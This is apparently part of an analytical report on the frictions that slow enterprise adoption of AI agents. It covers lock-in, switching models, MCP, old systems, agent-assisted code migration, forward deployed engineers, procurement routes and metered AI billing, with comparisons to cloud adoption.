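One likely reason is that lock-in hurts customers late. The *Cloud services market study final report* by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found that providers compete mainly for customers who are first moving to the cloud. A new customer therefore gets a discount now in exchange for a weaker bargaining position later, and many managers presumably accept that.

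Fear of lock-in did affect how companies used the cloud once they had moved. Large customers often use several providers, although most of their spending stays with one. One customer told the CMA that it kept related projects with a single provider to avoid egress fees. Another used Amazon's backup service, even though it lacked some features the customer wanted, because sending the data elsewhere would have cost too much.

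### Which parts of an agent are hard to move?

An agent is a model plus everything a company adds to make it useful. The ratings below are a judgement based on how agents work, not on measured switching costs.

| Part of the agent | What a switch involves | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Connect a different model and test it | Low, if another model is good enough |
| Software that runs the agent | Replace the program that calls the model, enforces limits and keeps logs | Low if it works with many models, high if the model's provider hosts it |
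| Instructions | Reword and retest what the company wrote for the old model | Medium |
| Memory | Export what the agent has saved and convert it | Medium, or high if the provider offers no export |
| Connections and permissions | Reconnect each system and approve the new agent's access | Medium, but slow in a strict company |

A programmer may need only minutes to replace the model, but testing the replacement takes longer. If the shop tests its old model and a new one on 500 past refund requests and each gets 96% right, each makes 20 mistakes. Those mistakes may be on different requests, so the models could disagree on up to 40 cases. Someone has to look at those cases and perhaps change the instructions. That might take a week or two, compared with the six months of rewriting in the cloud example.

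Companies also get regular practice replacing models because providers retire old ones. A company that has to retest its agent for each new version of Gemini can use the same tests to try Claude or GPT. Cloud customers did not get this practice because Amazon did not make them rebuild their applications every year.

The software around the model could tie buyers to a vendor more strongly, especially when it comes from a company whose products they already use. An agent built into Microsoft Office has easy access to the user's documents and email, and a rival's agent may not. The CMA has proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the regulator impose rules on the company. Stanciuc reports that the CMA would check whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft says that all its products, including Copilot,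 are open and work with others. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

Agents may also weaken lock-in to the cloud. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching, "at least to a degree", and rewriting is by far the largest cost in the example above. So far, the migration agents the CMA describes mainly help companies move from their own machines into the cloud, as the providers want.

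### What open standards make portable

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI systems to other software. To use it, the shop sets up a small program called an MCP server for its sales system. The server lists the actions available to the agent, such as "find order" and "issue refund", and the information each one needs. The model chooses an action, the agent's software sends the request in the standard format, and the server carries it out and returns the result.

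MCP saves work when a company has many agents and many systems. A company with five agent products and 20 internal systems would need 100 connectors to link every pair separately. With MCP, it needs 20 servers, one for each system, and each agent product has to support the standard once. If the company later replaces an agent, it can keep the servers.

But MCP doesn't move the agent's instructions or memory, and the new agent still needs its own credentials and security approval. The new model may also use the same action in different situations, for instance by issuing a refund when the old one would have asked for a photograph.

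MCP also doesn't make the system behind the server portable. An agent that reaches Amazon's database through MCP still depends on that database. For a range of their cloud services, Amazon and Microsoft support both MCP and A2A, a standard that lets agents from different suppliers work together. The CMA says only that these standards may, in time, make it easier to connect clouds or switch between them.

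### Do companies use several models?

Much of the data on how companies choose models comes from investors in the companies that make them. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* and found that 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that 11% of the teams it surveyed had switched model providers in the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had changed nothing.

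An 11% switching rate is more than ten times the CMA's rate for cloud customers, though the two groups are very different. It also suggests that most teams stay with their provider even when switching is fairly easy. A company that uses five models may still need every one of them, for example if it uses one for programming and another for customer emails. Both surveys are from 2025, before many companies had agents with much memory or many connections, so they are weak evidence of how hard it is to replace a mature agent.

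Companies can increasingly choose between models without leaving their cloud provider. Amazon, for example, now sells OpenAI's models as well as Claude. This makes the model easier to replace but may increase dependence on the cloud provider. Hogg and Bulla warn that AI could strengthen the largest cloud companies if they bundle models with marketplace discounts or get exclusive access to them. In 2025 the CMA found that AI played a limited role in customers' choice of cloud, but expected that role to grow.

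### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A company can also lose access to a supplier for reasons unrelated to price or quality. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). When the negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in their work for the Pentagon.

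Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the Pentagon had skipped the legally required notice and chance to respond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

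A defence contractor whose agents run on Claude needs to replace the model in its Pentagon work now, whatever the courts decide. The switch might take days if the contractor has already tested its agents on a second model. Otherwise, the agents may have to stop while it rewrites their instructions and repeats security checks.

The case gives defence suppliers, and perhaps other government contractors, a good reason to test a second model before they rely on an agent for important work. The testing could add a few weeks to a first deployment. Buying Claude from several cloud providers would not protect a contractor, because the restriction applies regardless of who sells it. Most private companies have less reason to wait, because the designation doesn't cover their ordinary business.

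## Will skills shortages and old systems delay agents?

Skills shortages and old systems will probably delay agents less than they delayed cloud migration, because a company can install an agent without moving its old software, and agents can do some of the technical work themselves. But they will likely still limit how fast companies adopt agents, because someone has to explain to the agent how the company does each new task, and few people can do that well.

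Both barriers result from a shortage of labour. A 20-year-old system is hardest to move when the people who built it have left and the company can't find anyone else who understands it.

### How a company moves an old application

Suppose the shop with the refund agent has a stock system from 2005 on a server in its back office, and wants to move it to Amazon's cloud. The work has roughly five steps:

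1. List what depends on the system. The sales system checks stock levels, the accounts program collects a file every night, and the warehouse prints labels from it. If the team misses one of these links, something stops working after the move.
2. Choose whether to copy, adapt or rewrite it. Copying is usually quickest. But AWS lists cases that call for a redesign, such as an application that nobody knows how to maintain or whose source code is missing.
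3. Move the data. The shop keeps selling during the transfer, so the team also has to carry over every change made since the first copy.
4. Test the new version. It has to give the same answers as the old one, quickly enough, with all its connections working.
5. Run both versions for a time. The shop compares their results, goes back to the old one if necessary, and eventually switches it off. Until then it pays for both.

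Companies may also have to delay moving an application for reasons that have little to do with its code. AWS advises leaving it in place for now if other applications have to move first or if the company has just upgraded it.

Fahmideh and colleagues asked 104 people with experience or academic knowledge of migration to rate the importance of its activities from 1 to 7. Planning and designing the cloud version both averaged 6.3, while documenting the old system and testing both averaged 6.1. Rewriting code averaged 4.7, adapting data 4.6 and building connectors 4.5. Fahmideh and colleagues include these last three among the activities their survey confirmed as important, but the averages were significantly below 5, the score for "somewhat important".

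The ratings suggest that success depended more on understanding the old system than on producing new code, which agents do very well. However, the ratings measure importance, not hours, and some migrations need no rewriting at all.

### How long migrations took and who did them

McKinsey's *Cloud migration opportunity* reports on a 2020–21 survey of nearly 450 chief information officers and other IT decision makers. Migrations were running more than three months late at 38% of companies, and the average company spent 14% more on migration each year than planned. RTInsights' *Over $100 Billion Wasted On Cloud Migration Overruns* reports that 75% of the companies were over budget and 7% were under. CIO Dive reports that 40% had exceeded their cloud budgets in another McKinsey survey of more than 800 executives at manufacturers.

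Delays of a few months can't explain why the public cloud's share of workloads has stayed near 30%. But those delays are measured only for applications still in a company's plan. McKinsey describes a pharmaceutical company that met just 40% of its first-year migration target, then cut its plans roughly in half. A later survey would not count the dropped applications as delayed, even though the difficulty of the work had kept them out of the cloud.

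Skilled staff were scarce throughout this period. The average company in McKinsey's survey covered about 35% of its cloud needs with its own staff and hoped to reach 50% by 2024. McKinsey estimated that this would require companies worldwide to hire or retrain at least a million cloud developers in three years. Contractors filled part of the gap, but many charged for their time, so they had little reason to hurry. The 15% of companies that had moved most of their spending on schedule were 57% more likely than the others to hire people with advanced cloud skills. Those skills may have sped up migration, or well-run companies may be more likely both to hire skilled people and to migrate on schedule.

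Foundry's *2025 Cloud Computing Survey* (2025), which covered 670 people involved in buying cloud services, still lists integration and the skills gap among the main obstacles. This suggests a continuing limit on the pace of migration more than a one-off delay.

Goldman Sachs reported from its June 2018 survey that more companies were "confronting the realities and challenges of migrating workloads and re-platforming apps", according to Becker's Hospital Review. Re-platforming means adapting an application to the system it will run on. Yet in Phaphoom and colleagues' 2011 survey, migration complexity ranked last among six concerns.

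The two findings can be reconciled. The 2011 question covered only moving everything at once, and many respondents worked for organisations with little experience of migration. By 2018 large companies had presumably moved many of their easier applications. Alsop (2017) reports in *Obstacles remain when it comes to moving mission-critical workloads into the cloud* that a Forrester study for the cloud provider Virtustream found migration "distinctly harder than cloud adoption".

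People also seem to have underestimated the work until they tried it. AWSInsider's *Most Cloud Migrations Miss the Mark on Budgets, Scheduling* (2017) reports a Velostrata poll of over 200 IT professionals, nearly all from organisations that had started or finished a migration. Of those polled, 62% said their first attempt had failed or been harder than expected. Velostrata sold help with migration, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty. But the result agrees with Goldman's remark, and both date from a time when companies had real migrations to judge by.

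However, old systems were not the only obstacle. In a 2017 survey for a British trade body, the Cloud Industry Forum (2017), lack of budget was the most common obstacle to moving more to the cloud, named by 35% of respondents. Integration with old systems was named by 29%, and money already invested in those systems by 27%.

### Why an agent can start without a move

The refund agent can work with the shop's old stock system wherever that system runs, as long as the agent can reach it. This is easiest if the stock system has an API, which lets other programs send it requests. A programmer can then link the system to the agent with a small connector, such as an MCP server. Without an API, a connector may still be able to read the system's database directly.

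An agent can also operate the stock system through its screen, as a clerk does, so the system needs no changes. The software that runs the agent takes a screenshot and sends it to the model. The model finds the box for the order number and replies with an action, such as a click at a certain position or some text to type. The software carries out the action and sends a new screenshot, and this repeats until the task is done.

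Companies have automated screens for years with scripts that click on fixed positions or named buttons, but these scripts can fail when someone redesigns the page. An agent can look for the button in its new place. Working through the screen is still slower than using an API and gives the agent more chances to go wrong. If a task takes 30 actions and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete only 74% of tasks without a mistake (0.99³⁰). Agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so more than 74% of tasks may still succeed. A connector avoids most of the problem by replacing the 30 actions with one request.

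Screen use therefore suits a first trial or a task that comes up a few times a day, but a busy shop would probably want a connector later. Neither method improves the old system. If that system updates stock levels only at night, the agent will promise customers kettles that the shop sold that morning.

But the company can put the agent to work first and modernise the application later, or never.

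### What an agent still needs

A company can start using an agent before cleaning up its data, but the agent may then act on bad records. IBM's *The biggest AI adoption challenges for 2026* says that companies with information in disconnected systems and inconsistent formats often spend more time cleaning and organising it than building anything with AI. IBM sells products and services for this work, but the problem is real. Suppose the shop has the same customer on file under two spellings. An agent that finds only one record won't see that the customer has already had two refunds.

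Language models can read a scanned letter or a clerk's rough notes, which older software mostly could not use. But if two systems give different addresses for a customer, even a better model can't tell which is current unless the records show it.

The agent also needs to connect to the company's applications. The average organisation has 957 applications and has connected only 27% of them, according to MuleSoft figures cited in DesignRush's *42% of Enterprises Say They're AI Ready, but Agents Hit Dead Ends*. MuleSoft sells integration software. The shortage of connections matters less for the refund agent, which needs only three or four systems, than for a company that wants agents in every department.

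Written procedures are harder to supply. The shop's policy may require a photograph of any broken item, but the clerks have stopped asking for one when the item is a certain brand of kettle, because it so often arrives broken. New clerks learn this from colleagues within a week. An agent will follow the policy until someone writes the exception down, and the clerks may not think to mention it.

Finally, someone has to specify the task and decide whether the agent does it well enough. For refunds, that could mean collecting a few hundred past requests, working out the right answer to each and testing the agent on them. The shop may need time from both an experienced clerk, who knows the job, and an engineer, who knows what agents tend to get wrong. It may then need more of the clerk's time to check the agent once it is running.

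### Can agents do their own installation?

This shortage may well ease as agents improve. If companies lack engineers, and agents can do engineering, then better agents should be quicker to install. Cloud migration did not get easier in this way, because renting a server did not rewrite the application meant to run on it.

In 2026 Anthropic used its coding agent, Claude Code, to translate Bun, a tool for building and running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The agents produced a million lines of code in under two weeks, and the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests before Anthropic adopted it. The team has fixed all nineteen faults that appeared afterwards. The model cost about $165,000 at list prices. Anthropic estimates that a project this size would previously have cost $3 million to $4 million over four years.

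The project began with a map of which files depend on which and a rulebook for turning each construct of the old language into the new one. Agents then tried the rules on a few files, which exposed two errors they would otherwise have repeated across 1,448 files. After that, many agents translated in parallel while others reviewed their work, and the compiler and tests showed what still needed fixing. Most of the human effort went into the rulebook and the trial.

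Bun was close to an ideal case because its original author ran the project and its large set of tests was written in a third language, so the tests worked on both versions. The shop's stock system has no author to ask and perhaps no tests. Anthropic says that agents can build the missing tests by comparing the new program with the old. In a second project, an Anthropic developer compared the two programs on seven realistic scenarios. Agents then wrote and ran a wider set over several nights and found small faults that the seven had missed. This method seems sensible, but comparing the programs can't show whether the old one was right.

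A project in South Korea is more typical of what companies face. LG CNS, an IT services firm, used Claude to rebuild a construction company's 20-year-old project management system, according to Anthropic's *LG CNS modernizes 20-year-old enterprise systems with Claude*. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the firm converted 1,340 screens and 2,888 of the system's 2,913 APIs, at about half the cost of a conventional rebuild. LG CNS usually works in teams of five to seven on such projects, and its senior engineers now spend their time dividing up the work and deciding its order.

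The system was still in final testing when Anthropic published the story. The 99% conversion rate therefore doesn't measure how well the new system works, and the "conventional" cost is an estimate for a project that never happened. Both companies also sell what the story promotes. Even so, a seven-month rebuild of a poorly documented system is good evidence that agents can help with old software as well as new code.

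Anthropic's figures imply a saving of about 95% for Bun, but they leave out the wages of the people involved. LG CNS's 50% saving covers a whole project for a customer. McKinsey's *In search of cloud value* gives a similar figure of 40% less time and money in early attempts to use generative AI to adapt and migrate applications. Today's models are much better, so 40% may now be too low. But for a full migration, a saving of about half looks like a better guide than 95%, because much of the work isn't translation.

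The same disagreement came up over COBOL, a 1959 programming language that many banks and governments still use. In February 2026, Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* argued that Claude Code could map dependencies and document forgotten workflows, letting companies modernise COBOL systems "in quarters instead of years". IBM, which has an interest in the answer because it sells the mainframes that run much of this code, replied that moving code can't reproduce decades of integration between hardware and software, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline cost prohibitive COBOL modernization*. But Ashley (2026), in *IBM vs. Anthropic*, points out that IBM's own COBOL coding tool uses Claude among other models, so the two companies disagree more about how much of the job AI can do than about whether it helps.

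Rosenbaum points out in *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?* that a company replacing a COBOL system needs every business rule in it. Rosenbaum works for Swimm, a competitor in this market, but arithmetic supports the point. If a bank's system contains 5,000 rules and an agent finds 99% of them, 50 are missing and nobody knows which. The bank then needs people who understand banking to look for them.

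### Skills and old systems in surveys about agents

Despite these successes, managers still name the old barriers. In Deloitte's *AI trends 2025*, nearly 60% of the AI leaders polled named either integration with old systems or risk and compliance as the main challenge in adopting agents, with lack of technical expertise close behind. Deloitte doesn't give the sample size. Its note that the percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding suggests that each person chose one answer. If so, integration with old systems alone probably got about 30%. In a separate LinkedIn poll, unclear business value ranked first.

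Deloitte's 2026 survey was much larger, with 3,235 leaders in 24 countries. DesignRush reports that worker skills were the biggest barrier to integrating AI, and that 84% of companies had not redesigned jobs around it. "Worker skills" may well mean the ability of ordinary staff to use AI, rather than the supply of engineers to install it. A company could train its staff to use AI and still have nobody to connect an agent to its stock system.

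Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* puts uncertain returns, weak governance and confusion over which platform to choose ahead of skills shortages and old systems. Uncertain returns may not be a friction. But Forrester also says that companies lack the discipline to coordinate agents that run for hours or days, and that agents added to unchanged workflows save time on tasks without transforming the work.

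These barriers are all self-reported, but they show that companies still complain about skills and old systems despite better coding agents. DesignRush also cites a finding from ServiceNow, which sells workflow software, that 16% of organisations had integrated AI workflows across their business in 2026, down from 30% a year earlier. The fall more likely reflects a different sample, or managers expecting more before they call a workflow integrated, than companies dismantling workflows they had already integrated.

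### Engineers from the AI suppliers

Hiring data are better evidence than surveys, because they show what companies will pay for. AI suppliers increasingly employ "forward deployed engineers", who work inside a customer's organisation and connect AI systems to its data and software. The data analysis company Palantir pioneered the role and had more of these engineers than ordinary software engineers until 2016, according to *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025).

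Job postings for forward deployed engineers rose more than 1,000% between the first eight months of 2025 and the same period in 2026, compared with 13% for technology jobs overall, according to Fore (2026), in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*. The median advertised salary was over $188,000, about 30% more than for other software engineers. But the growth started from a very small base. Nazarova (2026), in *Forward deployed engineers*, counts just over 7,300 US postings in the first nine months of 2026, far fewer than the million cloud developers in McKinsey's estimate. Some of the growth probably also reflects a new title for work that consultants already did.

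The suppliers are spending heavily on this work:

- OpenAI (2026) launched a separate deployment company in May with more than $4 billion and agreed to buy a consultancy with about 150 such engineers and specialists. A second purchase in July took the total into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).
- Anthropic, Blackstone and another investment firm formed Ode, which has about 160 engineers, as Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier Labs' FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise*, relays from The Wall Street Journal.
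- Amazon is putting $1 billion into a similar unit, according to Constantin (2026), in *AWS puts $1bn into forward-deployed AI engineers*.

OpenAI and Anthropic have the earliest access to the best agents and know more than anyone about using them. If agents could handle a whole installation, these companies would be the first to stop paying people to do it. They are hiring people for this work, which is strong evidence that human labour still limits deployment. They could be hiring even if agents save labour on each installation, because cheaper installation leads more customers to ask for it.

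OpenAI's description of a typical project helps explain why people are still necessary. Its engineers first find out where AI would be most valuable, then choose a few workflows with the customer's managers, and only then build and test a system. The first two stages are largely conversations with people who know the business.

A few hundred engineers can't visit every company. If OpenAI had 500, working in teams of five on six-month projects, they would finish 200 projects a year. The investors and consultancies behind the deployment company sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, so one project for each would take more than ten years. The consultancies will add their own staff, and engineers can reuse what they build, but the number of engineers will still limit how quickly complicated projects get done.

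Demand for forward-deployed engineers may also be temporary. The AI researcher Andrew Ng thinks the role is valuable but won't become the main kind of AI job, according to Huxiu's *AI前沿部署工程师(FDE)需求暴涨729% 硅谷巨头疯抢吴恩达却踩刹车* (2026). The article adds that most companies would rather use their own employees, partly because they fear a supplier's engineers will tie them to its products. It also says demand may fall as installation becomes more standardised.

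### Which work shrinks and which remains

The invented figures below illustrate why faster coding shortens an installation by less than one might expect. In this example, agents cut the technical work by 80%, halve the data work and help a little with writing down procedures, for example by drafting them from old emails.

| Work needed to install one agent | Days without help from agents | Days with help |
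|---|---|---|
| Connecting systems and writing code | 40 | 8 |
| Cleaning and matching data | 20 | 10 |
| Writing down procedures and exceptions | 20 | 15 |
| Choosing the task, preparing tests and judging results | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 53 |

The installation takes about half as long. Even if agents did all the coding and data work instantly, 35 days of work would remain, mostly for the clerks and managers who know the job. They have the least time to spare because they are still doing the work the agent is supposed to take over.

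A second agent in the same department should take less time because it can reuse the connections and much of the cleaned data. An agent for a new department needs new procedures and tests, so the time saving is smaller. The skills shortage is therefore likely to slow the spread of agents through a large company more than it delays the first one.

Small firms can't expect help from OpenAI's engineers, but many may not need it. A shop that uses a common sales program can wait for the program's maker to add a refund agent, already connected and tested, and then only has to supply its refund policy. Small firms adopted the cloud in much the same way, mostly through finished services such as email. The longest delays are more likely at large companies that still run software they wrote decades ago, because no supplier can prepare an agent for it in advance and few employees can explain what it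 does.

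## Will procurement cycles delay agents?

Procurement may delay a large company's first agent by several months, and a government department's by more than a year. But most buyers face this delay only once or a few times, and many can get agents from suppliers they already pay. Procurement would keep slowing adoption only in organisations that require a separate purchase for each agent.

### From request to signature

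Suppose the shop with the refund agent has grown into a national chain, and its head of customer service wants to buy the agent from a software company. The purchase has roughly five steps:

1. Business case: the head of customer service estimates what the agent will cost and save, and persuades a senior manager to back it.
2. Budget: the finance department finds the money, or puts the request off until next year.
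3. Tender: the purchasing department writes down the requirements, invites several suppliers to bid and compares their offers, often after a trial.
4. Legal terms: lawyers settle who pays if the agent refunds the wrong people, while the security team does its own review.
5. Contract: someone with the authority to commit that much money signs.

According to the research firm Gartner, the average technology purchase takes over 17 months. In late 2021, Gartner (2022) surveyed 1,120 executives about large technology purchases and found an average of 22 months in the public sector, though only 79 respondents worked there. About three-quarters of those 79 reported delays from the business case, changes in scope and reaching agreement on the budget. Much of the delay therefore comes before formal procurement begins.

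A more recent survey found much shorter times. Levelpath, which sells procurement software, polled 300 US procurement and supply chain managers in June 2026 about purchases of at least $10,000. Levelpath's *AI Tops Enterprise Buying Priorities Yet Takes the Longest to Buy* reports that the most common answer was 7 to 10 weeks for ordinary software and 16 to 20 weeks for AI. Comparing only these answers exaggerates the difference, because each came from about a quarter of respondents or fewer. *How Long Should an Enterprise Software Purchase Take?* (Rose, 2026) reports that in the same survey, 72% of AI purchases took 11 weeks or more, compared with 57% of other software purchases.

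The two firms' figures probably differ so much because Gartner asked about large-scale purchases, while Levelpath included anything above $10,000. Procurement managers may also start counting when a request reaches them, after the business case is finished. Four or five months seems a fair guess for buying a single agent, and a year or more for a company-wide system.

Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying*, based on a survey of nearly 18,000 buyers, reports that the average buying group has 14 members if the product includes generative AI and seven if it doesn't. Products with AI may also be more expensive, which would itself attract more reviewers. In Levelpath's survey, the most common cause of delay was the security review, at 58%. Part of the purchase time is therefore security review, and a forecast that added separate delays for procurement and security would count that part twice.

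### Why the cloud was awkward to buy

A company that already owned servers had a reason to keep them. Suppose it paid £10,000 for a server that it expected to use for five years. Its accountants spread the cost at £2,000 a year, so after two years the server is still worth £6,000 in the accounts. Moving to Amazon's cloud doesn't recover that money, and the company has to report a £6,000 loss unless it can sell or reuse the server. If keeping the server running costs less than renting one, the company does better to wait until the server needs replacing.

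Server replacement cycles can explain a delay of a few years. If a company replaces a fifth of its servers each year, it has a chance to move every application within five years. Migration would take longer only if the company kept buying new servers when the old ones wore out, and it must then have another reason for doing so, such as the difficulty of moving the application.

Company budgets were also poorly suited to cloud services. Companies usually keep a capital budget for things that last for years, such as buildings and servers, and an operating budget for running costs, such as wages and electricity. A department with permission to spend £1 million on servers could not necessarily spend it on renting them. Cloud bills also depend on use, so nobody could tell the finance department in advance exactly how much the year would cost.

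Public bodies also had tender rules. For contracts above a certain value, they generally have to advertise, let any qualified supplier bid and choose by published criteria. These rules work well enough for buying 200 servers at a fixed price, but less well for a metered service whose prices and features change. Officials have good reason to be careful because, as Gartner points out, each department may interpret the rules differently, and breaking them can bring bad publicity or even a risk of prosecution.

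### The G-Cloud catalogue

The UK government tried to solve this with G-Cloud, a catalogue of cloud services for public bodies. The government checks suppliers and agrees basic terms with them first. A hospital or council can then choose a service from the catalogue without running its own full tender. According to the Cabinet Office's *CloudStore opens for business*, the catalogue opened in February 2012 with about 1,700 services from nearly 300 suppliers. Buyers paid for what they used, and contracts lasted at most a year.

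G-Cloud made the last part of a purchase very fast. Its director said in 2014 that officials had placed one contract in three minutes and that buyers saved about 50% on average (Out-Law News, 2014). But the three minutes didn't include the time the buyer spent deciding what it needed, and Gartner's survey suggests that this decision takes up much of the purchasing time.

Public bodies spent £3.1 billion through G-Cloud in the 2023–24 financial year, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government's G-Cloud 15 framework*. Some of that spending would have happened without G-Cloud, but the catalogue probably would not have become so large if it had not saved buyers trouble.

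The scheme has also become more like the procurement it replaced. Its newest version, which The Stack reports opened on 10 August 2026, allows hosting contracts of up to eight years and puts hosting suppliers through stricter financial checks. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, told Computer Weekly that procurement officials had gradually turned G-Cloud into a traditional, risk-averse scheme. Shortcuts for buying agents could also become more like traditional procurement as buyers spend more money through them.

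### Cloud servers on an expense card

Employees could avoid procurement by paying for the cloud themselves and claiming the money back. At Amazon's original price of 10 cents an hour, ten servers cost $40 for a 40-hour week. A programmer could put that on a company card without asking anyone, and the IT department might not find out until much later.

Good figures on card purchases of cloud services are scarce. These purchases may help explain why so many CIOs told Morgan Stanley in 2016 that their companies used no public cloud infrastructure. Card purchases probably also sped up official adoption, since a company that discovers dozens of private accounts has a reason to sign one contract covering them all. But a programmer with a card could start a test server but couldn't move the company's accounts system, so these purchases could spread the cloud to many companies without much increasing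 the share of workloads that ran there.

### Buying agents through a cloud contract

A company with a committed-spend deal can often use it to buy agents. Suppose the chain has promised to spend $10 million with Amazon over three years but will probably spend only $9 million. It could buy a $500,000 agent from another company through Amazon's online marketplace and count some or all of the price towards the $10 million. The chain would have owed Amazon that money anyway, and the charge would appear on a bill it already pays.

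Omdia's *Hyperscaler Cloud Marketplace Sales to Hit $163 Billion by 2030* estimated in October 2025 that customers had promised to spend close to $470 billion with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, part of which could go to other companies' products. These budgets are already approved, so there is less need for long tenders, according to Omdia's *Hyperscaler marketplaces are exploding as a procurement platform for enterprise customers* (2026). The size of the market is uncertain. Omdia put software sales through cloud marketplaces at $30 billion in 2024, while Futurum, another research firm, estimated only $21 billion for 2025.

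Anthropic's accounts are better evidence. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). That is about $7.8 billion. The share has stopped rising quickly, since Amazon and Google alone accounted for 47% in 2025, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), which cites Reuters. The same article reports that Anthropic paid them about 16 cents of each dollar they brought in. Anthropic presumably pays that much because the cloud companies bring it customers who would otherwise be hard to reach.

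Some of these customers needed Claude to run in Europe, and others were probably start-ups with no purchasing department, so not all of them were avoiding a slow purchase. The revenue also covers every use of Claude, including plain chatbots. Still, this shortcut works for a large part of the market, and it exists only because companies moved to the cloud first.

Buying through a marketplace lets the chain skip the new budget request and some of the contract work, but it still has to check the security of a supplier it has never dealt with.

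### Agents inside software a company already has

The chain might not need to buy a refund agent. The maker of its customer service software could add one in an update, and an administrator could switch it on under the existing contract.

Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, estimate that companies spent $19 billion on AI applications in 2025 and that 37% of it (about $7 billion) went to established software firms. They work for Menlo Ventures, which has stakes in Anthropic and many AI start-ups, and they based their estimates on a survey of about 500 US decision-makers and their own model of the market. Their total leaves out AI features built into existing products, so buying from established firms as a shortcut through procurement probably accounts for more AI use than the 37% suggests.

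The other 63% went to start-ups, up from 36% a year earlier. Companies evidently will buy from new suppliers when they like the product, even though such purchases take longer. However, most spending on general office AI, $7.2 billion, went to assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, while agent platforms received $750 million. A company may be quicker to buy an assistant that drafts emails than an agent that sends payments.

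Switching on a feature may still require a new budget. If the supplier charges for each refund the agent handles, the finance department will want to know how many refunds to expect.

### Government-wide agreements

The US General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates prices that all federal agencies can use, much as G-Cloud does in the UK. In August 2025, it announced that each agency could use ChatGPT for a year for $1 (Government Executive, 2025). Similar offers for Claude and Gemini followed. GSA wanted to let agencies try the tools before going through a lengthy purchasing process, according to its announcement of a later deal.

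FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people. That took nine months, less than half of Gartner's average for a single government purchase. But having access to the tools doesn't mean people use them, and providing a ChatGPT account is different from deploying an agent in an agency's own systems.

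The nearly free period is ending for some of the tools. In late November 2026, GSA's *Buy SI* (the agency now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI") listed a 50% discount on metered use of OpenAI's models and 40% on Anthropic's. Gemini still cost $0.47 per agency, a price that lasts until February 2027. A department that never had to find money for ChatGPT now has to budget for a bill that grows with use. But the new OpenAI deal requires no minimum order and runs for 27 months, so the department can start small without another tender.

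### Agents that staff buy themselves

Employees are paying for AI on their own much as they did for the cloud. Tully and colleagues estimate that 27% of spending on AI applications starts with individual users rather than a central purchase, compared with 7% for other software. The share may be close to 40% when it includes tools that employees pay for with personal cards. The coding tool Cursor reached $200 million in revenue before it hired anyone to sell to large companies.

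Some of this use is approved, because a company often signs a contract once enough of its staff use a tool. Other surveys measure unapproved use more directly. In Levelpath's survey, 25% of buyers said teams had built AI tools without involving procurement. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals used AI tools their organisation had not approved.

This route suits some agents much better than others. A programmer can pay for a coding agent and run it on files already on a laptop. A clerk can't give a refund agent access to the chain's payment system, because somebody else controls that access. Individual purchases will therefore do more to spread agents that help one person than agents that take over a department's work. (The figures for the four shortcuts overlap, so they can't be added up. A company might discover Cursor through its programmers and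 then pay for it through Amazon.)

### Bills that are hard to predict

Metered billing creates the same problem for agents as it did for the cloud. Suppliers charge for tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, and a difficult case can use far more of them than an easy one. Suppose the chain's agent handles 10,000 refunds a month at 20 cents each, for a total of $2,000. If 5% of the cases are difficult and use 20 times as many tokens, the bill rises to $3,900 (9,500 × $0.20 + 500 × $4).

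Real overruns have been larger. Uber encouraged its engineers to use AI as much as possible, even ranking teams by their use, and spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, Fortune (2026) reports. By August, it had four times as many employees using advanced AI and had cut its cost per token, partly by changing the default model and showing engineers what they spent, according to *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026). Uber didn't say whether its total bill had fallen.

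Companies' token bills can rise even as tokens get cheaper. Rogelberg cites the consultancy Bain's finding that the cost of tokens halved in the year to December 2025 while companies' use of them grew by 450%. At those rates, spending would have risen to 2.75 times its earlier level (0.5 × 5.5).

In Levelpath's survey, 35% of organisations had received AI bills above budget, and 27% had users who stopped work because they reached a usage cap. Such a cap slows the use of an agent the company has already bought. Only 16% had pushed for a cost limit in their contracts. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described American companies as being in a "sticker shock phase".

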